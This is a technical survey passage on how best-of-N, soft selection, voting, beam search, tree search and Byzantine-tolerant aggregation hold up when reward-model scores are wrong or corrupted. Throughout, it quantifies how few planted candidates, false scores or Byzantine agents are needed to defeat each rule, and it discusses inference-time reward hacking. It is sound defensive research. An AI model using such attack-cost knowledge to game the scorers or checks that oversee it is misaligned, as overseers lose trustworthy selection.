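When a reward model's errors are Gaussian, large errors are so rare that an extreme score almost certainly comes from a right answer, so selection keeps improving as the number of candidates N grows. With Laplace errors, each extra point of error lowers the probability by the same factor, and selection reaches a plateau between the average and the best quality. Student-t errors have a heavy tail, so very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and selection ends up no better than picking a candidate at random. Gui and colleagues prove these three limits in general. With heavy-tailed errors,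 a more accurate reward model delays the return to average quality but does not prevent it.

The assumption that errors are unrelated to quality is essential. If errors are larger on bad answers, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than random choice. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on right answers and 2 on wrong ones. A candidate that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, one that scores 3 is right 45% of the time, and one that scores 6 is right less than 0.1% of the time. Wrong answers dominate the highest scores because their errors vary more. In simulations of this kind by Gui and colleagues, selection could get worse as N grew even when the reward model's ranking accuracy was 83%.

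A test on small candidate sets cannot rule out such a failure. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in the top share δ of the ranking, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A defect confined to the top 0.01% can change the result by at most 0.6 percentage points at N = 64, but by as much as 63 points at N = 10,000. On real sets of 32 candidates, they found that the top-scored eighth was worse than average for six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all six were in code generation.

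### The limits of any selection rule

The shape of the error tail is hard to know in advance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the reward model's average squared error over the base model's outputs is at most ε². A selection algorithm may draw samples from the base model, see their scores and probabilities, and return one output. Its regret is the gap in expected true quality between its output and that of a better comparison policy.

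The regret depends on coverage, meaning how often the base model already produces what the better policy would. Huang and colleagues measure it by

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over outputs y of the better policy,

where π*(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of y under the better policy and the base model. If the better policy always gives one correct answer and the base model gives that answer with probability p, then C = 1/p. A correct answer that appears 5% of the time means C = 20, and a large C means poor coverage.

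Every algorithm, however many samples it takes, provably has cases in which its regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 20 and an average squared error of ε² = 0.01, this is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit exists because a reward model can have a low average error and still be very wrong about rare outputs. An answer that appears 5% of the time has a weight of only a twentieth in the average, so its own squared error can be as high as 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, an error of about 0.45. More sampling can't reveal that error, because the reward model gives every copy of the answer the same misleading score.

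For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²),

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls with N because a larger set is more likely to contain a good candidate. The second rises with N because a larger set is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Balancing the two gives a regret of roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the lower limit for all algorithms scales as (Cε²)^(1/2). When Cε² is 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.03 before constants. They also show that best-of-N cannot do better than the cube-root rate in general. It does match the square-root rate, up to a logarithm, if N is well chosen and the better policy never favors any output by more than a modest factor. Questions with a single correct answer meet this condition as long as the model gives that answer reasonably often.

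Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to judging selection methods by true quality on a numerical scale, because nobody observes such a scale for essays or dialogue. People usually train and evaluate reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so they instead measure the win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a fresh one from the base model. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it still gets worse if N is too large. The choice of measure matters for safety because a win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one. A method can therefore have an excellent win rate and still return rare but very harmful outputs.

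### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, the number of samples, N, also determines how strongly the pipeline favors high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call inference-time pessimism. The designer sets the preference for high scores with a fixed parameter β, and N only has to be large enough.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over these candidates equals β.
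3. Give every output the weight w = max(0, score − λ)/β. Outputs below the threshold get a weight of zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Draw new candidates one at a time and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (highest possible score − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted candidate. If none of N draws succeeds, return one more draw without screening it.

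The returned answer then follows the base model's distribution, with each output's frequency multiplied by its weight. No output becomes more than M times as common as it was in the base model. In best-of-N the limit is N, which grows with every sample. In the pessimistic method, more samples improve the estimate of λ and make the unscreened draw less likely, but M stays about the same.

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are good and score 0.8, 69% are poor and score 0.3, and 1% are bad but score 1.0. With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.48. Good outputs get a weight of 3.2 and bad ones 5.2, so the method returns a good output 95% of the time and a bad one 5%, however large N is. Best-of-N does best at N = 10, where it returns a good output 88% of the time, but this falls to 8% by N = 256.

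At β = 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.16 and a third of the returned outputs are poor. At β = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.77 and 23% of the returned outputs are overrated. Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same trade-off. Up to a constant, the regret is at most √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β, which matches the lower limit when β = √(ε²/C). Designers seldom know C or ε², so they need to tune β. Results that start out better than the guarantee can still fall as N grows, but they cannot fall below it.

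Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule with a similar effect, which draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score. This rule also raises no output's probability by more than a factor of about M, and the bound on its win rate does not get worse as N grows. In the example, the top fifth of the ranking consists of the 1% of outputs that are overrated and 19% that are good, so the rule returns a good output 95% of the time. This result depends on good outputs being common. If only 2% were good and the rest poor, a random pick from the top fifth would be good only 10% of the time, and the best cut would be the top 3%, of which 67% would be good.

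Caution of this kind can therefore discard rare but excellent answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative in practice because it holds back all unusual outputs alike. They instead subtract a penalty from each candidate's score based on how unfamiliar the answer is. To measure this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its prediction error on each new answer. With 512 candidates per problem, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. But the pipeline still returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score, so an attacker needs only one bad candidate that scores highly and looks ordinary, and the breakdown point remains 1/N.

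### Soft selection and smaller candidate sets

Soft selection picks a candidate at random instead of always taking the one with the highest score. A candidate with score r is chosen with probability proportional to e^(ar), where the designer sets the sharpness a. At a = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as a grows the rule approaches best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed a, the distribution of the returned output approaches a fixed limit at a rate of 1/N as N grows. Soft selection therefore also stops getting worse eventually, but its weights rise exponentially with the score rather than linearly. The table shows the result of each rule for the example with 30% good, 69% poor and 1% overrated outputs, taking N as very large for the last three rows.

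| Rule | Good | Poor | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Best-of-64 | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Best-of-256 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Soft selection, a = 7 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Random pick from the top fifth | 95% | 0% | 5% |

No other value of a does noticeably better than 83% here. Any sharpness high enough to exclude the poor outputs also favors the overrated ones.

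Against a planted candidate, soft selection helps only if scores have an upper limit. If 63 candidates score 0.8 and the planted one scores 1.0, a lottery with a = 7 returns the planted one about 6% of the time. If the planted candidate can score 3, the lottery almost always returns it. Soft selection is also steadier when scores are close. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) shows that an arbitrarily small bias can flip best-of-N's output when the two top scores are nearly tied, while the probabilities in a soft lottery shift only gradually.

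A designer can also keep N small. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the best N for best-of-N, or the best sharpness for soft selection, meaning how strongly it favors high scores. HedgeTune converts scores to ranks between 0 and 1 and needs a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. The best sharpness is the point at which higher-ranked outputs among those selected are no longer better on average. Increasing sharpness beyond that point lowers true quality. In a simulation where the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of outputs, well-tuned soft selection improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples.

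Tuning N is easier if quality has a single peak as N grows, because the search can stop at the first decline. Khalaf and colleagues state that expected quality has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is too general. Suppose outputs in the bottom half of the reward model's ranking are wrong, those from there to the 99th percentile are right, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are wrong, and those above that are right. Best-of-N is then right 92% of the time at N = 5, 6% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000. The turning-point theorem of Gui and colleagues gives the missing condition, that Q itself turns at most once.

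Neither a cap on N nor a soft rule is clearly better in general. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that where best-of-N overoptimizes, a soft rule with some sharpness does better at the same N. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), which tests selection among robot actions, found only a modest benefit, and no single sharpness was best throughout. On the six combinations where Gui and colleagues found a bad top eighth, a cap on N and a soft rule each raised accuracy by about nine percentage points.

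*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) blends exponential and straight-line weights for each prompt, based on an estimate from the top scores of how many candidates crowd near the maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that when high scores are rare, only exponential weights favor the few top candidates strongly enough, and that straight-line weights are safer when the top is crowded. They call a crowded top a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors that Gui and colleagues describe. The method needs no labeled answers, but the shape of the scores alone can't show whether the top candidates are right. In the data of Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of how spread out the top scores were did no better than chance at predicting where a cap on N would help.

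### Between scoring and voting

A random pick from the top-scored candidates ignores whether they agree. Suppose instead that the pipeline keeps the top K of N candidates by score and takes a majority vote among them. If all the honest candidates are correct, an attacker needs more than K/2 bad candidates that score highly and give the same answer. The numbers for N = 64 are as follows.

| Candidates kept (K) | Bad candidates needed | Share of the 64 |
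|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 16 | 9 | 14% |
| 32 | 17 | 27% |
| 64 | 33 | 52% |

K = 1 is best-of-N and K = 64 is an ordinary vote. Honest mistakes lower the count, as they do in any vote.

This rule is far less vulnerable to the reward model's errors than best-of-N at moderate N. If 1% of outputs are overrated and all give the same wrong answer, the chance that nine or more appear among 64 candidates is about one in 60 million. But this protection disappears if N grows while K stays at 16. With 1,600 candidates, about 16 are overrated, and they win the vote about 98% of the time. Keeping a fixed share of the candidates avoids this problem. *Chronos* (2026) does so in a working system, but it then weights the votes by score, which gives overrated candidates extra influence.

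A pipeline can also reverse the order and require agreement before scoring. It discards every answer that fewer than s candidates give and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. An attacker then needs s matching candidates with top scores, so the breakdown point is at most s/N. A larger correct majority doesn't help, so with s = 4, four top-scoring planted candidates defeat 60 correct ones.

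As with agreement before release, a high threshold makes it easier to block the correct answer. If c candidates are correct, replacing c − s + 1 of them is enough to block it. With ten correct candidates and s = 8, this takes three replacements. The rule therefore fails after s or c − s + 1 replacements, whichever is smaller, and is most robust when s is about half of c.

The threshold also has to rise with N, since an overrated answer with a probability of 1% will appear four times in about 400 samples. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum share of the candidates, α, so s = αN. In its theory, α is three quarters of the probability p that the model gives the correct answer. With enough samples, the correct answer passes this threshold and answers with a probability below p/4 almost never do. Since the squared error averages at most ε² over all outputs, an answer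 with a probability of at least p/4 can have a squared error of at most 4ε²/p. The rule can therefore lose only about √(ε²/p), plus any error in the correct answer's score. This loss matches the best possible rate and doesn't increase with N.

Di and colleagues also prove that if wrong answers are much more common than the correct one, voting can fail even when a perfect reward model weights the votes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they drew 500 candidates per problem from a small model. Best-of-N solved 83.6% and majority voting 86.4%. Discarding answers that appeared only once raised best-of-N to 86.0%, and keeping only those that appeared at least eight times raised it to 87.4%.

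The rule doesn't protect against a wrong answer that is both common and overrated, and it discards a correct answer that is rarer than the threshold. Like voting, it doesn't work for essays and proofs, but picking at random from the top-scored share does work for them.

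## Theory of tree search with corrupted scores or branches

The tree search in the baker's example is called beam search. It keeps a fixed number w of partial solutions, known as the beam. At each step, the language model writes b continuations of each one. The search then keeps the w of the resulting wb partial solutions that the process reward model scores highest.

With w = 1, this is greedy search. With b = 1, the search discards nothing before the end, so it becomes best-of-N.

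*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) calls a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Once beam search discards its last viable partial solution, it cannot reach the correct answer, because it only extends the partial solutions it kept.

### How many false scores a beam tolerates

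Greedy search fails as soon as one non-viable partial solution outscores every viable one, while beam search of width w fails only if at least w non-viable ones do. If the uncorrupted scores rank viable partial solutions first, an attacker who can only raise scores has to raise those of w non-viable ones. An attacker who can also lower scores can instead lower those of all v viable ones, so the number of false scores needed is the smaller of v and w.

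With w = 16 and b = 4, the process reward model assigns 64 scores per step. Defeating the beam takes 16 false scores if at least 16 solutions are viable, but only one if a single solution is viable. Because the attacker needs to succeed at only one step, 16 false scores are enough to defeat a 30-step search, which is 0.8% of the 1,920 scores it uses.

Width only helps a viable path survive the search. If the pipeline then returns the finished solution with the highest score, one false score at the end is enough to make it return a wrong solution, as in best-of-N.

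Joo and Klabjan also ask how often ordinary scoring errors defeat a beam. They assume that a score is the sum of the true value, a systematic bias of limited size and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each partial solution. Their argument sets a cutoff. The beam loses every viable member if all the viable solutions score below the cutoff and at least w non-viable ones score above it. With m viable and n non-viable solutions, this gives

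P(beam loses every viable member) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^m · P(Binomial(n, r) ≥ w), where r = 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and λ is how far the cutoff lies above the highest noise-free score of any viable solution. Γ is the largest amount by which any viable solution's noise-free score exceeds that of any non-viable one. The bound holds for every λ, so one can pick the λ that makes it largest.

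Suppose one of 16 partial solutions is viable and its true value is 2σ higher than that of all the others, with no bias.

| Beam width | Chance of failure guaranteed by the bound | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 24% |
| 4 | 5% | 11% |

The actual risk is about twice the bound in this example. A wider beam reduces it but does not remove it.

Writing more continuations makes it more likely that at least one is viable. If each continuation of a viable solution stays viable with probability 0.1, all of them fail 66% of the time with four continuations and 19% with 16. But writing more also creates more non-viable solutions that could be scored too highly, so Joo and Klabjan warn that extra sampling may not help. Their Gaussian assumption weakens this warning. If viable solutions make up a fixed share and have a fixed lead in score, that lead eventually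 decides the ranking, as Gui and colleagues found for best-of-N with Gaussian errors. A bias that ranks some kind of wrong step above the right one is more dangerous, because more sampling cannot correct it.

### Small losses over many steps

If a search that is still viable has at least a chance δ of failing at each step, its chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. With a 2% chance of failing per step, its chance of surviving is at most 55% after 30 steps, the depth at which Joo and Klabjan stop their searches, and 13% after 100. To survive 30 steps 95% of the time, a search needs a chance of failing below 0.17% per step.

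This doesn't require the losses at different steps to be independent, because each δ is a probability given everything that happened before. Long searches fail more often because each step adds another chance of failure, even if scores don't get worse with depth. Joo and Klabjan assume that later scores are more accurate, since the final answer is closer.

The two kinds of scoring error have different effects. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that can return to an earlier choice. If a checker wrongly rejects viable states at rate α, a viable path survives m checks with probability (1 − α)^m. Wrongly keeping a dead branch only adds time, provided the search eventually tries the alternatives. In beam search, a dead branch also takes a place that a viable one could have used.

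The product formula probably overstates the danger for models that correct themselves. A language model can write that its last step was wrong and start again, so almost every partial solution is viable in the strict sense. The formula fits best when such corrections are rare.

Backtracking can prevent the losses from compounding. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) first shows how small errors grow without it. In its example, every string of *a*'s and *b*'s is correct, so an ideal sampler would produce them all equally often. The scorer overrates by, say, 10% any partial string that ends in *a*. A sampler that follows these scores then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is hard to notice over a few steps, but over 10,000 steps a typical string contains far too many *a*'s.

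The remedy is a random walk that can undo steps. At each move, the walk either stays in place or goes to a neighboring partial solution. It steps back with a weight equal to the current score, and forward with a weight equal to the next solution's score times its probability under the base model. An overrated partial solution can delay the walk, but in the long run, how often the walk visits each finished answer depends only on that answer's score and its probability under the base model.

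The guarantee requires exact scores for finished answers and partial scores that are wrong by at most a fixed factor. The work needed grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length. A false score of zero violates the condition on partial scores, and the walk then never enters that branch. If the only viable first step receives a zero, the search fails even with backtracking.

### Spreading the beam

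Beam search handles independent scoring errors better than correlated ones. A process reward model that overrates one mistaken line of reasoning may well overrate close variants of it, and together they can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore use a maximin rule, which chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest total score after subtracting the largest total error they consider plausible.

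They assume that similar partial solutions have similar scoring errors, and measure similarity from 0 to 1 using the reward model's internal representation of the text. Under this assumption, the largest total error of a set is B√S. B limits the size and roughness of the error, and S adds up the similarities between all ordered pairs in the set, including each solution's similarity of 1 to itself. The rule maximizes

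total score − B√S.

With 16 solutions, the penalty is 16B if they are identical (S = 256) and 4B if they are completely dissimilar (S = 16).

Suppose a beam has room for two of three partial solutions. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the others. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. With B = 0.3, that pair is worth 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19, while the first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.43 = 1.27. The maximin rule therefore keeps the first and third. If B is below about 0.15, it also keeps the first two.

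Voting uses agreement between candidates as evidence that they are right, whereas the maximin rule treats similarity as a risk that they are wrong together. Joo and Klabjan argue that many chains of reasoning can share a plausible misconception while the correct continuation is rare. When correct paths resemble one another, however, the maximin rule may drop some of them in favor of unrelated mistakes.

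Their theorem about failed beams gives a condition under which the maximin rule would not choose an ordinary beam whose members are all non-viable, but it also has a limit, since it doesn't show that the beam the rule does choose contains a viable solution. Suppose the weakest member of the failed beam has a similarity of at least α to the others, and the best viable solution has a similarity of at most β to them. If the viable solution's score is less than B(α − β)(w − 1)/w behind the weakest member's, swapping the two improves the maximin objective, so the rule would not choose the failed beam.

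An attacker can still fill the beam with w dissimilar, overrated solutions. The protection also depends on B, which Joo and Klabjan estimate by a rule of thumb when they lack true step scores. In their tests, maximin search usually did better than ordinary guided beam search.

### Votes taken in layers

A tree can also combine finished branches by repeated majority vote. Each group of three leaves votes, the winners vote in groups of three, and so on up to the root. Suppose every honest leaf gives the correct answer. To control the root, an attacker needs two of the three groups below it, two of the three in each of those, and so on down to the leaves. In a tree of depth d, this takes 2^d of the 3^d leaves.

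| Depth | Leaves | Leaves needed to win the layered vote | Leaves needed to win a flat vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 (44%) | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 (30%) | 14 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 (20%) | 41 |

The outcome depends on where the corrupt leaves are placed. The correct answer also needs only 16 well-placed leaves at depth 4, so it can win even when 65 of the 81 are corrupt. Fewer and larger groups are safer: if the 81 leaves vote in nine groups of nine and the nine winners then vote, the attacker needs 25 leaves instead of 16.

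Statisticians know this arrangement as the remedian, which Peter Rousseeuw and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1990 to approximate the median of a long stream of numbers with little memory. A computer stores b numbers, replaces them with their median, stores b such medians, and continues in the same way for k layers. Labo (2024), in *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, gives the breakdown point for odd b as

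((b + 1)/(2b))^k.

With b = 3, this is (2/3)^k, which falls toward zero as layers are added. Even with very large groups, it is only about (1/2)^k. *The Robustness of Estimator Composition* (Tang and Phillips) studies breakdown points for the general case, where one estimator summarizes separate parts of the data and another summarizes the results.

Random corruption gives the opposite verdict. If each leaf is independently wrong with probability ε and all wrong leaves agree, a group of three elects the wrong answer when two or three of its members are wrong. The probability of this is

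3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

Applying the formula once per layer reduces a 20% error rate to 10%, then 3%, then 0.3%. Any rate below one half falls toward zero as layers are added, while higher rates rise toward one. Labo uses the same formula to describe how the distribution of the remedian's output changes with each layer. With random data, the remedian approaches the true median as layers are added, even though its breakdown point falls to zero.

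Layered voting is still less accurate than a flat vote over the same leaves. With 20% random errors, a flat vote over 27 leaves fails about 0.02% of the time, while three layers of voting fail 0.3% of the time. The layered figure also assumes that errors are independent within each group. If the three leaves in a group are always right or wrong together, the first layer corrects no errors and the error rate after three layers rises to 3%.

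### Average and maximum backup

Monte Carlo tree search normally doesn't discard branches permanently. It repeatedly follows a path from the root to a leaf, scores the leaf, and updates the value of every node on the path. This update, called a backup, usually assigns each node the average or maximum of the scores below it.

Suppose two branches have ten leaves each, scored from 0 to 1. Every leaf in the better branch scores 0.7, and every leaf in the worse branch scores 0.5. To make the worse branch win, an attacker must change the following numbers of scores.

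| Backup rule | Raising scores in the worse branch | Lowering scores in the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Under maximum backup, one inflated leaf can set the value of every node above it, however large the tree. Best-of-N has the same weakness. Averaging raises the number of inflated leaves needed to three of the 20 in this example, or 15%.

Even without corruption, averaging tends to underestimate a node's value, because the average includes poor continuations that a good player would avoid. Taking the maximum tends to overestimate it, because the highest-scoring leaf is often one whose score is too high by chance. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) proposes a power mean, which raises each branch's value to a power p, averages the results weighted by visit count, and takes the p-th root. At p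 = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

A high power also makes the rule behave more like the maximum, which tolerates little corruption. If 99 visits have a value of 0.3 and a branch with one visit has a false value of 1, the average is 0.307, while the power mean is 0.315 at p = 2 and 0.631 at p = 10.

A search guided by average rewards can also fail when every score is exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, here with 20 binary choices, every ending earns a reward of 1/512 if the first choice is 1. If the first choice is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward after an initial 0 is only 1/1,024, so an initial 1 scores higher. By the tenth step, a beam search of width 512 or less has dropped every path that could earn the full reward. A sampler that picks answers in proportion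 to their rewards finds a full-reward answer a third of the time. Even greedy search would find one if the scores measured the best reachable reward instead of the average.

If the set B of bad outputs contains every answer with a reward below 1, beam search has a breakdown point of zero in this example, because it returns an answer in B even when no scores are corrupted.

### When scores decide where the search looks

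The count of three leaves in 20 assumed that the search visits a fixed set of leaves. In Monte Carlo tree search, scores also decide which leaves it visits. The common rule UCT picks the branch with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln M/m),

where m counts visits to the branch and M counts visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a branch whose leaves should score 0.7 receives two false zeros in its first four visits. Its average drops to 0.35, and the search switches to a branch that should score 0.5. If the search visited each branch 500 times regardless of score, two zeros would lower the average by only 0.003. But low scores reduce later visits, so the false scores make up a large share of the average for much longer. So no fixed fraction of false scores is safe under averaging.

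Research on multi-armed bandits makes this precise for a single choice. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards, and upper-confidence rules such as the one above come from that field. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proves that an attacker can make such a rule choose a particular inferior option in nearly all of T rounds with total corruption that grows only like √(log T). Since √(log T) only doubles between a thousand rounds and a trillion, the average corruption per round shrinks toward zero. Zuo also proves that an attacker cannot succeed with much less. Against ε-greedy, a rule that explores at random at a decreasing rate, the total has to grow like log T.

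This result doesn't carry over unchanged to a reasoning pipeline, because Zuo's attacker can change a reward by any amount, whereas a pipeline can clip scores to a fixed range. Zuo cites an earlier attack on the same rule whose total grows like log T, but that is also a vanishing share of T rounds. The bandit result also doesn't cover the choices a tree adds below the first one.

Those further choices cause trouble even when nobody interferes. The bonus assumes that the rewards from a branch are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) points out that this is false inside a tree, where a branch's rewards change as the search below it changes its choices. A branch can therefore look bad for a very long time because the search has not yet found its best leaf.

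*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) gives an example in which averaged rewards mislead a tree search. A player can stop at once for a reward of 0.95, after one step for 0.90, and so on down to 0. Only a player who continues through all 20 steps gets 1. Each step forward makes the average look worse until the end. The paper shows that the kind of search used in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, with averaged rewards and no initial preference between moves, needs more than 10^200 attempts to find the best leaf, whereas trying every path in a binary tree of that depth would take about a million.

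One remedy is to back up pessimistic values. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) give each action the lowest expected value over all rewards and outcome probabilities within a set distance of the observed ones. They prove that the error in the root's estimate of the worst-case value shrinks like 1/√n after n simulations, as fast as in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The guarantee covers a simulator that differs from the real world by no more than the set distance, but does not cover an attacker who picks which scores to change during the search.

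### Errors in shared steps

A false step near the root affects every path below it. In the baker's problem, suppose a search keeps both 6 × 14 = 84 and 6 × 14 = 74 as first steps and finishes 16 branches. Those 16 branches share only two results for the first multiplication. If 12 of them descend from the second and make no further mistakes, all 12 reach 74 − 50 + 20 = 44, which beats the correct answer, 54, by 12 votes to 4.

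Shared steps also weaken the protection that a wide beam gives. In a beam with 16 places and four continuations per solution, one overrated partial solution can produce four overrated continuations at the next step and 16 at the step after. If their scores stay high, they fill the beam, and its width has only delayed the failure by two steps. This could easily happen with a scorer that checks whether each new step follows from the previous one, because later steps may follow validly from a wrong one. The maximin rule helps here because descendants of the same mistake tend to be similar.

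The way a pipeline combines step scores affects how long a low early score holds down a partial solution's rating. Joo and Klabjan's experiments rate a partial solution by its average step score. If a bad first step scores 0.1 and all later steps score 0.9, the average rises from 0.5 after two steps to 0.82 after ten. Using the lowest step score instead would keep the rating at 0.1, but one falsely low score would then permanently lower the rating of a good partial solution.

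Errors can spread even from branches the search has abandoned. Phua and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide when to backtrack in logic puzzles and similar tasks. The networks read a record of the whole search, and they sometimes made different decisions about identical states because the search had reached them by different routes. When the researchers hid the earlier decisions, leaving only the problem and the current state visible, the decisions became identical. The researchers suggest that clearing old steps from a language model's context might have a similar effect.

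Running several independent searches limits the damage from one bad early step to one search. If each of five such searches has a 55% chance of staying viable, the chance that at least one does is about 98%, though the pipeline still has to identify the right answer among the results. Searches that start from the same misprinted question are not independent, and they can all fail together.

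## Results from Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation

The vote counts so far assume that one trustworthy program receives every vote. Agents that exchange messages may have no such program, in which case each must work out the result from what the others say. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analyzed this situation in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different recipients. The three proved that n agents who can't sign their messages can agree despite f Byzantine ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, so fewer than a third may be faulty.

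### Three agents and one liar

Suppose agent A has to report a number to agents B and C, who may tell each other what they received. If B and C are both honest, they must accept the same number. If A is honest, every honest recipient must accept the number A sent.

Suppose B hears "54" from A, while C tells B that A said "34". Either C is lying about an honest A, or A told the two of them different things. B sees the same messages in both cases. If C is the liar, B has to accept 54, so B must also accept 54 when A is the liar. But when A is the liar, C is honest and hears "34" from A and "54" from B. By the same reasoning, C must accept 34, and the two honest agents disagree. Replacing each agent with a group of f agents extends the argument to n = 3f.

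A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A sends its number to B, C and D, and those three pass it on to one another. Each then takes the majority of the three reports it holds. If A is honest and D lies, two of the three reports that B and C each hold are true. If A is the liar, B, C and D are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

A trusted program that counts votes raises the limit to one half, because each agent sends its vote only to that program and can't send different votes to different agents. With three agents, two honest votes for 54 outvote one liar, so n = 2f + 1 is enough if the honest agents agree. Digital signatures have much the same effect when messages arrive within a known time, because B can show C what A signed.

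If delays have no known limit, the one-third bound applies even with signatures. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) attributes this to the attacker's ability to split the honest agents into two groups that settle on different values. Suppose there are three agents, and two matching votes settle the answer. Honest agents B and C vote 54 and 34, and their messages to each other are late. The attacker, A, sends B a signed vote for 54 and C a signed vote for 34, so B settles on 54 and C on 34. With four agents, one of them dishonest, and a threshold of three, this split can't happen, because any two winning groups share at least two agents, and at least one of those is honest and votes only once.

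A sampling pipeline that collects its candidates in one program has a breakdown point of at most one half, and errors among the uncorrupted candidates lower it. For agents that debate over a network without a coordinator, the maximum is one third, unless they sign their messages and can rely on them arriving within a known time. If a coordinator relays all the messages, the maximum is again one half, but a corrupted coordinator can defeat the system alone.

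Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Xu and Ounis built a protocol in which ten agents, at most two of them Byzantine, judge claims about the climate. In one test round, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". The two Byzantine agents also voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie. The protocol's published tie-breaking order favored "support", so it issued a valid certificate with five signatures for the honest minority's view.

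If the winner leads by more than f votes, f corrupted agents cannot have decided the outcome, because they can add at most f votes to the winner's lead. The same count applies to added votes in ordinary voting. Requiring a three-vote lead increased abstentions, cutting the share of rounds that ended in a decision from 90% to 72%. When the Byzantine agents could read the honest votes before casting their own, the share fell from 92% to 64%.

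### Combining vectors from untrusted workers

Distributed training raises a similar problem with numbers instead of votes. Many machines, called workers, each use their own data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. A central server averages these gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine worker can force any fixed weighted average to any value. With seven workers and a plain average, it does this by sending seven times the target value minus the sum of the other six gradients. The paper assumes that the server is reliable, so the ceiling on the share of Byzantine workers is one half.

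Suppose five honest workers send (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). If two corrupted workers send (10, 10) and (50, 50), the average of all seven becomes (10, 10).

Selecting the submitted vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others also returns (10, 10). The average always minimizes that total, and the corrupted workers chose (50, 50) so that the average would equal their other vector. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such a rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two.

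Their own rule, Krum, scores each vector by summing its squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, where f is the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate. With three neighbors in the example, (2, 2) has a score of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the other honest vectors have 5, and (10, 10) has 113 + 113 + 128 = 354. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score, (2, 2).

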